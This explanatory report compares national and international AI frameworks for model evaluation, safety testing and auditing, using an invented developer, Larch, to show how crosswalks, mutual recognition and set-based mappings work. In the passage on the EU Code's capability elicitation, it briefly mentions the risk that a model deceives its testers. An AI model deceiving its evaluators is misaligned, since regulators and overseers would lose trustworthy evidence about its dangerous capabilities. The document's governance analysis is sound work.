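# Interoperable AI standards: crosswalks between national and international frameworks for model evaluation, safety testing and external auditing

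## Who writes AI standards, and what evaluations and audits do

AI standards are documents that describe how organisations should build, test and manage AI systems. Governments, international committees and AI companies have each written such frameworks, most of them since 2023. Developers often release the same model in many countries at once. Interoperability is the degree to which work done under one framework can be used under another, even if the two are not identical. The usual first step towards it is a crosswalk, a document that matches the elements of one framework to those of another.

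The word "framework" is used for documents of very different force. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is a law that companies selling covered systems in Europe must comply with. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work, is a formal standard, meaning that a recognised standards body agreed its text by consensus. Following it is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, wrote its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as voluntary guidance and published it without an outside vote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, is a company's own safety framework, which OpenAI can change without anyone else's agreement. It describes which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and which safeguards it will apply.

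These boundaries shift because a legislature can write voluntary guidance into a statute, and European law gives harmonised standards a legal effect that other standards lack.

### The bodies and their procedures

NIST is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its Information Technology Laboratory maintains the AI RMF. A separate unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute), evaluates advanced models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. Its diplomatic duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary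 regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is in some tension with the laboratory's role, in NIST's words, as a "neutral convener". A foreign regulator has some reason to keep these duties in mind when the centre proposes a common method, though they don't make the centre's measurements wrong.

NIST drafts its guidance itself, takes comments and decides what to do with them. For the AI RMF, NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The centre works in a similar way. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a 60-day comment period on a draft guide to automated tests of language models, and anyone could email remarks in any form. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another round on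 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for AI since September 2026, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with AI's help. NIST also writes "zero drafts", which it offers to formal standards committees as a starting point. Schlenoff's *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (2026) describes the first two as dealing with testing and with documentation.

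Formal international standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national standards bodies, so a company or a ministry takes part through its country's member. ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the joint committee on information technology above it, also gives SC 42 the job of advising other ISO and IEC committees that work on AI applications. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry association that builds AI benchmarks, among the organisations with liaison status. Liaison organisations can contribute to SC 42's work, but only national bodies can vote.

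A majority of the subcommittee's participating members must approve a proposal for a new standard, and at least five must actively back it and nominate experts. A working group of experts, who act as individuals and not as national delegates, then writes a draft. The participating members comment and vote on it in as many rounds as they need to reach consensus on the technical content. All ISO member bodies then have three months to consult nationally, comment and vote, a stage called the enquiry. Under ISO's stated rule, the text passes if two-thirds of the participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote, the draft needs the support of 20 of the 30 and fails if 11 of the 40 oppose it, so a country that took no part in the drafting can help to defeat it. A final two-month yes-or-no ballot uses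 the same thresholds.

Europe has its own pair of organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which covers electrical matters. They too share an AI committee, JTC 21, with a Danish secretariat. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts international standards, including those of SC 42, and produces European ones that support EU legislation. Drafts normally go through a public enquiry and then a formal vote of the national members. For a standard that the European Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* requires votes to be counted twice, once over all members and once over a narrower group, the "Blue-type" members. If the two counts disagree and talks don't resolve the disagreement, the narrower group decides by weighted vote. The rule follows a 2022 change in EU law meant to limit the influence of outsiders on standards that support European legislation.

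JTC 21 is open to a fairly wide range of participants. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) counted around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, with observers from Japan and Canada and representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses. According to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*, recognised societal organisations of this kind may submit an opinion on a draft during the final ballot. Measures to speed up the work have limited some of this participation. In October 2025, with the AI Act's standards running late, CEN and CENELEC (2025) handed six of the most delayed drafts to a small drafting group and allowed the formal vote to be skipped if the enquiry result was positive. The enquiry stayed open to everyone, but if its result was positive,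 the comments would go into the next version of the standard, after the current one was published.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of government bodies, not a standards body. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members met in San Diego, confirmed the new name and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members publish what they can agree on, without the ballots that ISO and CEN use. Industry and civil society groups joined the 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and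 open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also describes the Network's first best-practice document. The members don't all have the same aims for the Network. The British government presents it as a way to build public trust in AI, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds the aims of reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

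### The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI RMF has four core functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation; Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect; Measure covers testing and monitoring; and Manage covers decisions about the risks found. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation has evaluated and documented a system's security and resilience. NIST leaves the organisation to decide how to evaluate them and what level of security is enough. It adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that users may choose among the categories. The framework has no certification scheme, so a company that says it follows the AI RMF may have adopted all of it or very little. The White House's AI Action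 Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is revising the framework. Govern 3.1, on diverse teams, seems at risk of being cut or changed, and any crosswalk that cites a deleted or renumbered subcategory will need updating.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Its requirements cover how an organisation runs its AI work, and no clause sets a score that a model must reach. Clauses 4 to 10 are mandatory. They require the organisation to define the scope of its management system, give its leadership responsibility, assess risks and impacts, provide staff and resources, control its operations, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects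 such as data quality, the AI system's life cycle, information for users and relations with suppliers. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38, but it must compare its own controls with the list and justify each omission in a written statement of applicability. Because the clauses are written as requirements, using the word "shall", an outside body can check them one by one and issue a certificate.

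### One model, five procedures

Evaluation, safety testing, audit, certification and accreditation are different activities, though people often use the terms as if they were levels of the same thing. The example of an imaginary company, Larch, and its new language model, Larch 1, shows how much they differ.

Larch starts with an evaluation, which uses a stated method to measure what the model can do or tends to do. It gives Larch 1 a set of 200 hacking exercises, certain software tools and a fixed amount of computing per exercise, and the model solves 124 of them, or 62%. With better tools or a larger computing budget the figure might be 75%, so the number means little without the conditions. NIST has warned that many real evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The 62% is also neither a pass nor a fail, because nobody has yet specified any requirements for the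 model to meet. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes the official definition of conformity assessment as a demonstration "that specified requirements" are fulfilled.

Safety testing checks whether a system, including its safeguards, stays within a stated limit on risk. The term has no settled definition, and some people apply it to any evaluation of a dangerous subject, but the narrower use is more helpful. Larch decides that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get working malicious software out of the finished product may succeed. Its testers make 5,000 attempts and succeed 15 times, which is three times the limit. Larch strengthens its filters, and the testers succeed only twice in another 5,000 attempts. The product now passes, though Larch set the limit itself. The AI RMF allows this. Under Measure 2.6, the remaining risk must not exceed the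 organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation determines for itself under Map 1.5.

An audit examines something against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. Suppose an AI developer called Larch hires an outside firm to check whether it kept to its published safety framework. The auditors read the test logs, compare the tested version with the version on sale, and interview the manager who approved the release. They conclude that Larch followed its framework, except that it changed the model's standing instructions after the last round of tests. They run no hacking exercises of their own. Some audits include new tests, but they don't have to.

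Next, Larch wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO doesn't provide certification (ISO, *Conformity assessment*), so Larch applies to a commercial certification body. The body's auditors look at Larch's risk assessments, internal audits, staff training and statement of applicability, and it then issues a certificate for the management system. The certificate would be equally valid whether Larch 1 had solved 20% or 95% of the hacking exercises, so a customer would be wrong to take it as proof that the model is safe.

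Accreditation is one step further from the model, because it examines the certifier. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks whether the certifier is impartial, does its audits properly and has auditors who know enough about AI. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* defines accreditation as third-party attestation of a body's competence "to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks", so a certifier accredited for information security audits is not automatically accredited for AI management systems, which have had their own standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, since 2025. The accreditation body may watch the certifier's auditors at work in Larch's offices, but it has no reason to examine Larch 1 itself.

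### First, second and third parties

Each of these procedures also depends on who carries it out. NIST calls the supplier the first party, the buyer or user the second party, and anyone who is independent of both and has no interest in their transactions a third party. A test of Larch 1 by Larch's own staff is first-party assessment, a hospital group's test on its own records before it buys is second-party, and an independent laboratory's test is third-party. According to StandardsPortal, a supplier can test, inspect and issue its own declaration of conformity, and a buyer can test, but only a third party can certify or accredit. A company that says it "certifies itself" has therefore only made a supplier's declaration.

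NIST puts government in a separate category because of its role in regulatory requirements. CAISI fits this category awkwardly because it is a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements rather than to enforce a rule. Measure 1.3 of the AI RMF allows assessments by either independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

An evaluation's independence is also separate from its depth. A third party with two days of ordinary customer access to Larch 1 may learn less than Larch's own testers, who have months and can switch the filters off. But the third party has less reason to make the results look good, which may matter more to a reader in another country who knows nobody at Larch.

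### Four senses of interoperability

Suppose Larch now takes its paperwork from the United States to Europe, Singapore and Japan. Its frameworks could be "interoperable" in any of four senses, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others.

A careful reader can compare the texts of two frameworks and find that a subcategory of the AI RMF and a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 cover the same subject. This comparison doesn't require testing any model.

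Evaluation results can be compared only if they measure the same thing. A laboratory in Seoul runs hacking exercises on a rival model and reports 48%. Larch's 62% is the better score only if the two evaluations used similar enough exercises, tools, computing budgets and scoring.

One rule can substitute for another, so that a company that meets the first has also legally met the second. Only a legislature or an authorized regulator can allow this substitution, however closely the texts match.

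An authority or customer in one country can also accept an audit report or certificate from another country without repeating the work. Accreditation exists because this requires trust in the people who did the audit.

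## Why interoperability matters when a model is released

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, has finished a stronger model, Larch 2, and plans to release it in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom in the week starting Monday 1 March 2027. Larch 2 is a frontier model, a general-purpose model roughly as capable as the best on the market. Larch will keep the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own servers and sell access to the model.

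### What each government wants to see

Apart from the frontier-model laws of some American states, only the European demands on Larch are required by statute. Article 55 of the AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Larch can decline to follow the Code and show compliance by other means, but it can't opt out of the duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall.

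The European Commission (2025) text of the chapter requires evaluations throughout a model's life, so Larch can't stop after testing in February. Appendix 3 requires the evaluations to have internal validity, meaning the result is correct for the test Larch ran. For example, the answers hadn't leaked into the training data and the scoring script worked. The evaluations also need external validity, meaning the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. Finally, they must be reproducible, so that another team with the same materials and settings would get consistent results. Suppose Larch 2 breaks into 80% of a set of practice networks that have no defenders. That figure may be correct and reproducible but still be a poor guide to how the model would do against a bank with a security team on duty.

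The appendix also covers capability elicitation, adjusting prompts, tools and settings to find out what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the duty as using at least state-of-the-art methods and matching the abilities of people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could fine-tune Larch 2 or connect it to hacking software, Larch has to do the same when testing it. The methods should also reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers.

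Under the rules as the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes them, Larch must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model in addition to running its own tests. It is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and can't find any. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. How much access is adequate in a given case is open to argument. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

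The American arrangements are harder to describe because the main document is secret. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer helps the government select. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

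Officials finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported this on 3 August 2026 without describing the contents. The White House has not published the framework. It was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement it made with a nonprofit in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

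Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the White House's meetings with industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, Larch would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it.

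NIST's centre for evaluating advanced models works under separate voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, when the centre was still called CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

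On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe it as four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that reviews the auditors' reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the controls should cover models' capabilities and alignment, and that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The signatories have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as 31 December for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for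 minimum internal standards. Stan lists no date by which the auditor must finish. We assume that Larch has joined on the same terms.

In Britain, AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Larch can refuse, or agree to some tests and not others.

| Regime | Evidence | When | Who provides it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and the Code's Safety and Security chapter | Risk assessment, valid and reproducible evaluations, proof that safeguards work | Before release and throughout the model's life | Larch, plus independent external evaluators unless an exemption applies | The Act is binding; the Code is optional |
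| US: framework under Order 14409 | Access for classified tests of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Larch gives access; federal agencies test | No, though critics say it is in practice |
| US: agreements with the NIST centre | Access for evaluations that bear on national security | Before release | Larch gives access; the centre tests | No |
| US: White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor's assessment, a board committee's review | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027, no date for the finished audit | Larch's safety team, auditor and board | No |
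| UK: AISI | Access for the institute's own tests | By agreement, typically before release | Larch gives access; AISI tests | No |

The American 30-day period is counted back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release. If those partners get Larch 2 on 15 February, two weeks before the public, federal access could begin on 16 January, 44 days before the public launch. Axios reports that officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible, so Larch would need a nearly final version by mid-January. If it then retrains the model in early February to fix a weakness that its European evaluators found, the American agencies will have tested a different version from the one it releases.

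The US government can also disrupt the schedule. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who wasn't an American citizen. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these episodes to argue that the American scheme is "voluntary" in name only. Two episodes in one summer don't prove a lasting system, and both came before the framework was complete. Still, a developer in Larch's position would be rash to assume it could freely refuse the request. A directive like June's would also shut out many of the people at AISI and any European evaluator who were supposed to test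 the model.

### The argument for reusing evidence

Larch's compliance staff would like to prepare much of this material once. The argument for letting them do so has four premises.

1. Larch is releasing one model, whichever country the customer lives in.
2. The governments want overlapping evidence about it.
3. Few people can produce that evidence, and they have little time before release.
4. A government can use evidence that someone produced for another government without weakening its own protections.

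If all four hold, Larch and its evaluators should produce the shared evidence once, in a form every government can use, and spend the remaining time on what is specific to each place.

Larch 2 has the same weights in every country, but Larch may use stricter filters in one country or give the model different standing instructions there. Evaluators may also want different versions. Under the Code, external evaluators may need the version with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, while American officials reportedly prefer something close to the finished product. A measurement of what the model can do without safeguards should carry over from one country to another fairly well, but a test showing that the filters stop 999 of 1,000 malicious requests carries over only if Larch uses the same filters in both places. Larch's records therefore have to identify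 the exact version of Larch 2 and the safeguards used for each result.

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine require a developer to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of its model and act to reduce them. Nearly all also require security measures, such as protecting the model's weights against theft.

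This is good evidence that Larch could write one safety framework and adapt it, but weaker evidence that it could run one set of tests, because two laws that both require a risk assessment may differ about which risks count. CSIS found that all the American bills cover cyberattacks, serious crimes with minimal human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. The comparison leaves out the unpublished federal framework and AISI's testing, so it doesn't show how much overlap Larch would find in March.

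Hacking is the clearest shared subject between the European and federal American tests, but secrecy can prevent the two governments from using the same evidence. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Larch might learn that Larch 2 is a covered frontier model without learning which exercises it solved, or under what conditions. Larch then couldn't show the European Commission that the result was reproducible, and nobody can write a crosswalk for a document they haven't seen.

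Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous and reduce the confidence that others can have in it. The Code exempts companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected shortages. The Accord adds to the demand. The White House published the Accord's dates on the evening of 3 December, which gave six large companies 28 days to hire auditors. Auditing a company's controls differs from measuring a model's skill at hacking, but the two jobs probably draw on some of the same people.

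An example with invented numbers shows how a shortage of specialists could limit testing before a launch. Suppose evaluating whether a model helps with chemical weapons takes three specialists ten working days each, or 30 person-days, and only these three have the necessary knowledge and security clearances. In the 30 calendar days before launch, they have about 21 working days each, or 63 person-days in total. Separate evaluations for three governments would take 90 person-days, so one government would have no evaluation before the launch. A single shared evaluation, plus five person-days for each government's questions and extra requirements, would take 45 person-days and leave 18 to spare.

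The real numbers could be more favorable than these. Governments also have their own testers, so Larch's evaluators don't have to do everything. But a more serious problem with the premise is that developers control much of the shortage Charnock and colleagues describe. Larch decides when to give outsiders access to the model, what to show them and for how long. A common reporting form doesn't help an evaluator who gets two days and a public login. The premise does support common rules on access, which would let teams in Brussels and London start with the same model version on the same morning.

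The premise is only that evidence can be reused without weakening protection. This is possible when each body makes its own judgement about what the evidence means. Suppose Larch gives the Commission and AISI the same record of a hacking evaluation, with the model version, the tools, the computing budget, the failed attempts and the scoring method. The Commission decides that the risk is too high without stronger filters. AISI sees that the tests contained no industrial control systems and runs its own tests.

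Interoperability could also do harm. Suppose an official with 40 files on her desk sees that another government has accepted the result, and accepts it too. Her government no longer checks, though nobody has changed the rules. The problem gets worse if ministers notice that the office rarely runs tests and cut its technical staff. The premise therefore holds where the receiving government can see the full record, ask for more, and pay for staff who understand the answer. Europe's reproducibility duty helps with the record. The American framework makes the same openness difficult, and it is unclear whether allies may see the models. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and Conner asks whether the framework precludes sharing models with other governments.

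The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Larch can sensibly prepare one safety framework, one description of the model and one well-documented set of its own evaluations for all three places. But it can't assume that officials elsewhere will accept the American government's results, or that evidence about hacking will satisfy an official who has asked about manipulation.

### Does repetition catch mistakes?

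Critics of reuse rightly point out that if one team tests Larch 2 badly and three governments rely on the result, all three will be wrong. The American framework already raises the same worry within one country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outside party to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

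The benefit of a second evaluation depends on how often it misses the same things as the first. Suppose a competent evaluation has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability that Larch 2 has. If three teams work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But real teams read the same papers and tend to use the same elicitation tricks, so their mistakes are correlated. If the second team misses the ability in half of the cases where the first did, the chance that both miss it is 10%, which is still much better than 20%.

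Now suppose that one team tests the model, and Larch's staff spend three weeks fitting the result into a European model report, a file for AISI and a binder for the Accord's auditor. The chance of a miss is still 20%, because the staff have run no new test. They may also have added errors when retyping the figures.

People who defend duplication often want results confirmed, while companies that complain about it often mean the paperwork, and both can be right. Interoperability should cut the reformatting but keep the repeated tests, and could even free up time for more. In the chemical weapons example, the 18 spare person-days would allow a partial second test with different tools. AISI would be a natural choice to run it, since its testers are independent of Larch and no statute ties them to a fixed form. They would add more by testing the weakest part of Larch's evidence than by producing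 a third version of all of it.

This reply depends on someone spending the savings on a second test. Larch has little commercial reason to do so, and a finance ministry may prefer to keep the money. An agreement to accept another government's evidence would be safer if it named the results that need to be repeated independently, such as any finding that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold.

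### Will common rules settle at the weakest level?

If the three governments wrote one set of requirements together, the one that wanted the weakest rules could refuse anything stronger. The development of AI rules so far gives some evidence for this fear. According to CSIS, the strictest approaches in American states failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, and the two least strict frameworks were the ones that companies had written or negotiated. CSIS also finds that European rules cover a wider range of models and dangers than those of any American state. A common text that all sides could sign today would probably drop large-scale manipulation and might well make outside evaluators optional. Companies may directly influence the American side of such a text, because, as *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports, the task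 force in charge of the Accord may let them form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

Interoperability doesn't require a common text, though. The Commission can accept a sound American hacking test, if it can see the test, and still require evidence about manipulation. Reuse can also be uneven. A file that meets the stricter European rules can cover most of what AISI wants to know, while AISI's narrower file can supply only part of the European one.

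Companies may also move towards the strictest standard, because preparing one file that meets it is often cheaper than keeping three. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate which practices will shape global expectations. This seems plausible for written safety frameworks, which a company can reuse at almost no cost. It is less convincing for expensive external evaluations, because Larch could also respond to strict rules by releasing the model in Europe six months late. The fear that standards will fall to the weakest level is well founded for negotiated common rules, but much less so for one-way acceptance of evidence.

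### Are the methods ready?

Testing methods for frontier models change quickly, but a standard takes years to develop. If a committee had fixed a hacking evaluation in 2024 with 50 short exercises and ten minutes of computing for each, models that can work for days would now pass all 50, and the evaluation wouldn't distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. Worse, a company could keep reporting the result because the standard still listed the evaluation.

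The Code avoids this trap by requiring the state of the art instead of naming a test, but this makes the requirement less precise. Two competent evaluators can disagree about which elicitation method is currently the best, just as Larch and its evaluator can disagree about what counts as "appropriate" access. The requirement stays current as the science changes, but it gives a small company little idea of what to do.

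Another option is to standardise how evaluators describe a test before standardising the test itself. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template, based on the Code, for a company's safety framework. It has headings for the evaluation team's qualifications, the resources available, the choice of evaluations and how rigorously the team carries them out. A company can therefore change all its evaluations and still use the same headings. METR had already revised the template once, having based the previous version on an earlier draft of the Code.

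Forms can also go out of date, though more slowly. A box for "number of attempts per exercise" suits a test with short questions but makes almost no sense for an evaluation in which a team of AI agents works on one network for a week. Larch's evaluators would need room to explain why the box doesn't fit, and the officials who read the form would need enough training to follow the explanation. If both conditions are met, it seems safe to agree now on how to record the model version, access, tools, computing budget and scoring. But it seems premature to agree on the exercises themselves, or on a pass mark, for most of the dangerous capabilities these governments care about.

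## What a crosswalk is and what each row claims

If Larch prepares one file on Larch 2 for several authorities, somebody has to match parts of the file to parts of each framework. The usual tool is a crosswalk, which in its simplest form is a two-column table. One such table on NIST's website puts Govern 1.3 of the AI RMF beside three clauses from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001: 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment). Under Govern 1.3, an organisation has a process for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. From the row alone, Larch can't tell whether following the clauses is enough to meet Govern 1.3, or whether meeting Govern 1.3 is enough to satisfy the clauses.

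A crosswalk is a list of claims about pairs of items. Each claim has the form (a, r, b), where a is an item in one edition of one document, b is an item in one edition of another, and r is the relation that the mapper believes holds between them. In a plain two-column table, r can only be "is related to".

### Documents that resemble a crosswalk

A gap analysis lists the items in a target framework that an organisation's practices, or another framework, don't cover. A gap analysis of Larch might show that the company has no internal audit programme, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A crosswalk mainly lists the items that match between frameworks, and it contains no facts about Larch.

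A crosswalk leaves the two texts it maps unchanged, along with any disagreements between them. A joint standard, by contrast, is a single text that two or more bodies have agreed on and treat as their own, as ISO and IEC do with ISO/IEC 42001.

A profile adapts one framework to a particular use. NIST (2025) describes its Generative AI Profile as a way to help organisations manage risks that generative AI creates or increases. The profile suggests actions under the AI RMF's four functions. A profile doesn't need a second framework, but someone can later write a crosswalk to it from another framework, as Singapore did from its AI Verify testing framework.

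In a mutual recognition agreement, each side promises to accept the other's tests, certificates or accreditations. Only a body with authority over acceptance can sign such an agreement, whereas anyone can write a crosswalk. The two sides don't need similar rules. For example, a laboratory in Japan can test a product against European rules, and European authorities can accept its report, without anyone comparing those rules with Japan's.

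### Four ways to map two documents

The most careful account of what r can be comes from cybersecurity. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe four styles of mapping. They wrote the report for security and privacy documents but expect the approach to work for any kind of information.

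The plain style, which Scarfone and colleagues call a concept crosswalk, records only that two items are related. It is quick to make and suits a table that points readers to more information or a first draft that a working group will refine. The only clue to what a row means is the mapper's stated purpose, and many mappers don't state one. Scarfone and colleagues say such tables save people only "a little time", because users still have to read both documents to find out how the items are related.

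A supportive mapping records whether achieving one item helps to achieve another, and the mapper can specify how. One item can be an example of how to achieve another. For instance, running a simulated attack is one way to evaluate a system's security, as Measure 2.7 of the AI RMF requires, but an organisation could use a different method. An item can also be integral to another, which means the second can't be achieved without it. Or it can precede the other: Larch has to set its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) before it can show that the remaining risk is within it (Measure 2.6). Two items can also be identical in wording, equivalent in meaning, or contrary. The contrary label is useful for comparing legal rules. If Larch had to delete its test logs after 30 days under one rule and keep them for two years under another, a plain crosswalk would list the rules as a match because they share a subject.

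A set-theory mapping records how much of one item lies inside another. The mapper picks one of five relations and gives a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the words), semantic (comparing the meanings) or functional (comparing the results of carrying the items out). The relation can depend on the rationale. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has an item about managing identities and credentials for "users", and its Privacy Framework has almost the same sentence about "individuals". The two items only overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

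A structural mapping records parents and children, usually within one document. In the AI RMF, for example, Measure contains Measure 2, which contains Measure 2.7. This leaves almost no room for opinion, but it does not help compare the AI RMF with other documents.

A mapper can turn any of the richer styles into a plain crosswalk by deleting the extra columns, but recovering that information requires going back to the texts.

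### Requirements as sets of conditions

The set relations are easiest to understand if each item is a set of conditions that an organisation must meet.

| Relation of A to B | Example | An organisation that meets A has met | An organisation that meets B has met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A = {1, 2}, B = {1, 2} | all of B | all of A |
| Subset of | A = {1, 2}, B = {1, 2, 3} | part of B | all of A |
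| Superset of | A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {1, 2} | all of B | part of A |
| Intersects with | A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} | part of B | part of A |
| No relationship | A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} | none of B | none of A |

Suppose item A requires a test report to give the model version, date, tools, computing budget, scoring method and result. Item B, in another framework, requires those six things and four more: the failed attempts, the evaluators' qualifications, the raw logs and an independent repeat of the test. A's requirements are then a subset of B's. Meeting B therefore means Larch has also met A, while meeting only A leaves four of B's ten requirements unmet.

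A plain crosswalk has the same row, "A – B", whichever framework Larch started from. A company moving from B to A can safely rely on that row, but one moving from A to B would submit an incomplete report and might not find out until an official rejected it. The 60% could also make the company's position look better than it is, because the independent repeat may cost more than the other nine conditions together.

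Real requirements don't always divide so neatly. Some contain thresholds, so a rule that requires 1,000 test attempts includes one that requires 100, though neither text mentions the other's number. The word "or" causes more trouble because it makes a requirement longer but weaker. "Use an outside assessor or an internal expert" is easier to meet than "use an outside assessor", so the longer text is the subset. A mapper who compares subjects or counts phrases will get the relationship backwards.

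### Joining two crosswalks

Organisations often have a crosswalk from framework A to B and another from B to C, but joining them does not reliably show what A and C share. Suppose A has conditions 1, 2 and 3, B has 3 and 4, and C has 4 and 5. Condition 3 is a manager's approval of the test, and condition 4 is a named contact for incidents. Both crosswalks correctly have a row, because A and B share the approval and B and C share the contact, but A and C have no conditions in common. An organisation that has met A and joins the two rows will wrongly conclude that this gives it evidence for the authority behind C, when meeting A satisfies none of C's conditions.

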